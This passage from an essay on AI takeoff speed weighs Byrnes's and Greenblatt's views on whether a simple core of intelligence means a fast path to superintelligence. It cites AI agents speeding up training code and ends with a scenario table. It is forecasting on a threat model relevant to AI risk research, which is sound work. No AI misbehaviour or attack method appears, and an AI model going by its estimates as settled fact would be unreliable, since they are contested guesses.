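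Tomasik expects people to have found most of the available improvements by then. He quotes an online commenter who argued that anything that could help a near-human AI write software would already be in ordinary programmers' tools. This has largely happened, since coding agents now look for improvements every day. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11 percent, which is useful but far from a tenfold gain.

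A better test would be to give a new AI engineer the code that a leading laboratory uses, after its staff and their existing AI tools have tuned it. Large gains in the first few weeks that then levelled off would be good evidence of slack, especially if most of them came from neglected components. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini was a small test of this kind, and it shortened training by only 1 percent. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of some training code is weaker evidence, because a skilled person could also speed up that code a lot within a day.

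### A simple core doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff

Byrnes estimates that a new, brain-like method, which he expects to replace language models, would take 0 to 30 person-years to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Language models became useful by imitating human text, but a brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't do anything impressive until it had every component that superintelligence requires, so its developers would have finished almost all the work by the time people noticed the method.

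This is much like the argument from a missing component, even though Byrnes believes in a simple core. He also expects the new method to need very little computation. He guesses that a single gaming chip could be enough to train a human-level AI, and that training might take a couple of weeks with some parallel computing. Progress from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence would then take at most two years, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

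Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that language models also have a simple core. A 30-page guide could explain much of it, but researchers still needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's models. He expects early versions of a brain-like method to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters of chips, perhaps combined with language models. To match the best experts, an early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

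Closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten halvings. At one halving every seven and a half months, this would take just over six years. At MIRI's catch-up rates, it would take between 1.7 and 2.5 years. If AI made research ten times as fast as its normal pace, it would take seven and a half months. So a simple core is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Greenblatt expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

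The two also disagree about what to learn from Go. Greenblatt estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player's. He adds that Go programs took years to pass through the human range. Byrnes compares the programs before AlphaGo to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new method he expects. Greenblatt points out that if this comparison is right, language models will automate a lot of human work before the new method arrives, so it won't appear in a world like today's.

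Byrnes doubts that developers could speed up progress earlier on by adding separate pieces of the brain's design to language models. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the important part, and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful methods, such as learning from reward. Another commenter responded that the simple core could consist of perhaps 20 separate innovations. The genome has plenty of room for them, and each one probably had to be useful to evolve. A few might be enough for an AI that was very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and researchers could then spend years finding the rest.

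Greenblatt's view fits the history of language models better. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* noted that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. Developers added these methods to language models after the Transformer, so they still needed years of further invention even with a simple core. Byrnes's estimate could still be right for an undiscovered method, but only if its early versions are both cheap and easy to overlook.

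The speed of takeoff therefore depends on who does the tuning as well as on how intelligence is built. In this table, the columns show who does most of the tuning from about human level onwards:

| | People tune | AI tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple core** | *Early phase:* hard to predict, since someone has to find the core. *Takeoff:* months to two years if Byrnes is right, longer if the first versions are inefficient | *Early phase:* shorter if AI can help find the core. *Takeoff:* probably months, or a few years if every test needs a large training run |
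| **Many parts** | *Early phase:* long, probably with useful partial systems along the way. *Takeoff:* years or decades, unless only one part is lagging | *Early phase:* long at first, then quicker as AI takes over the work. *Takeoff:* months if the parts are loosely linked and quick to test, years if they are tightly linked or slow to test |
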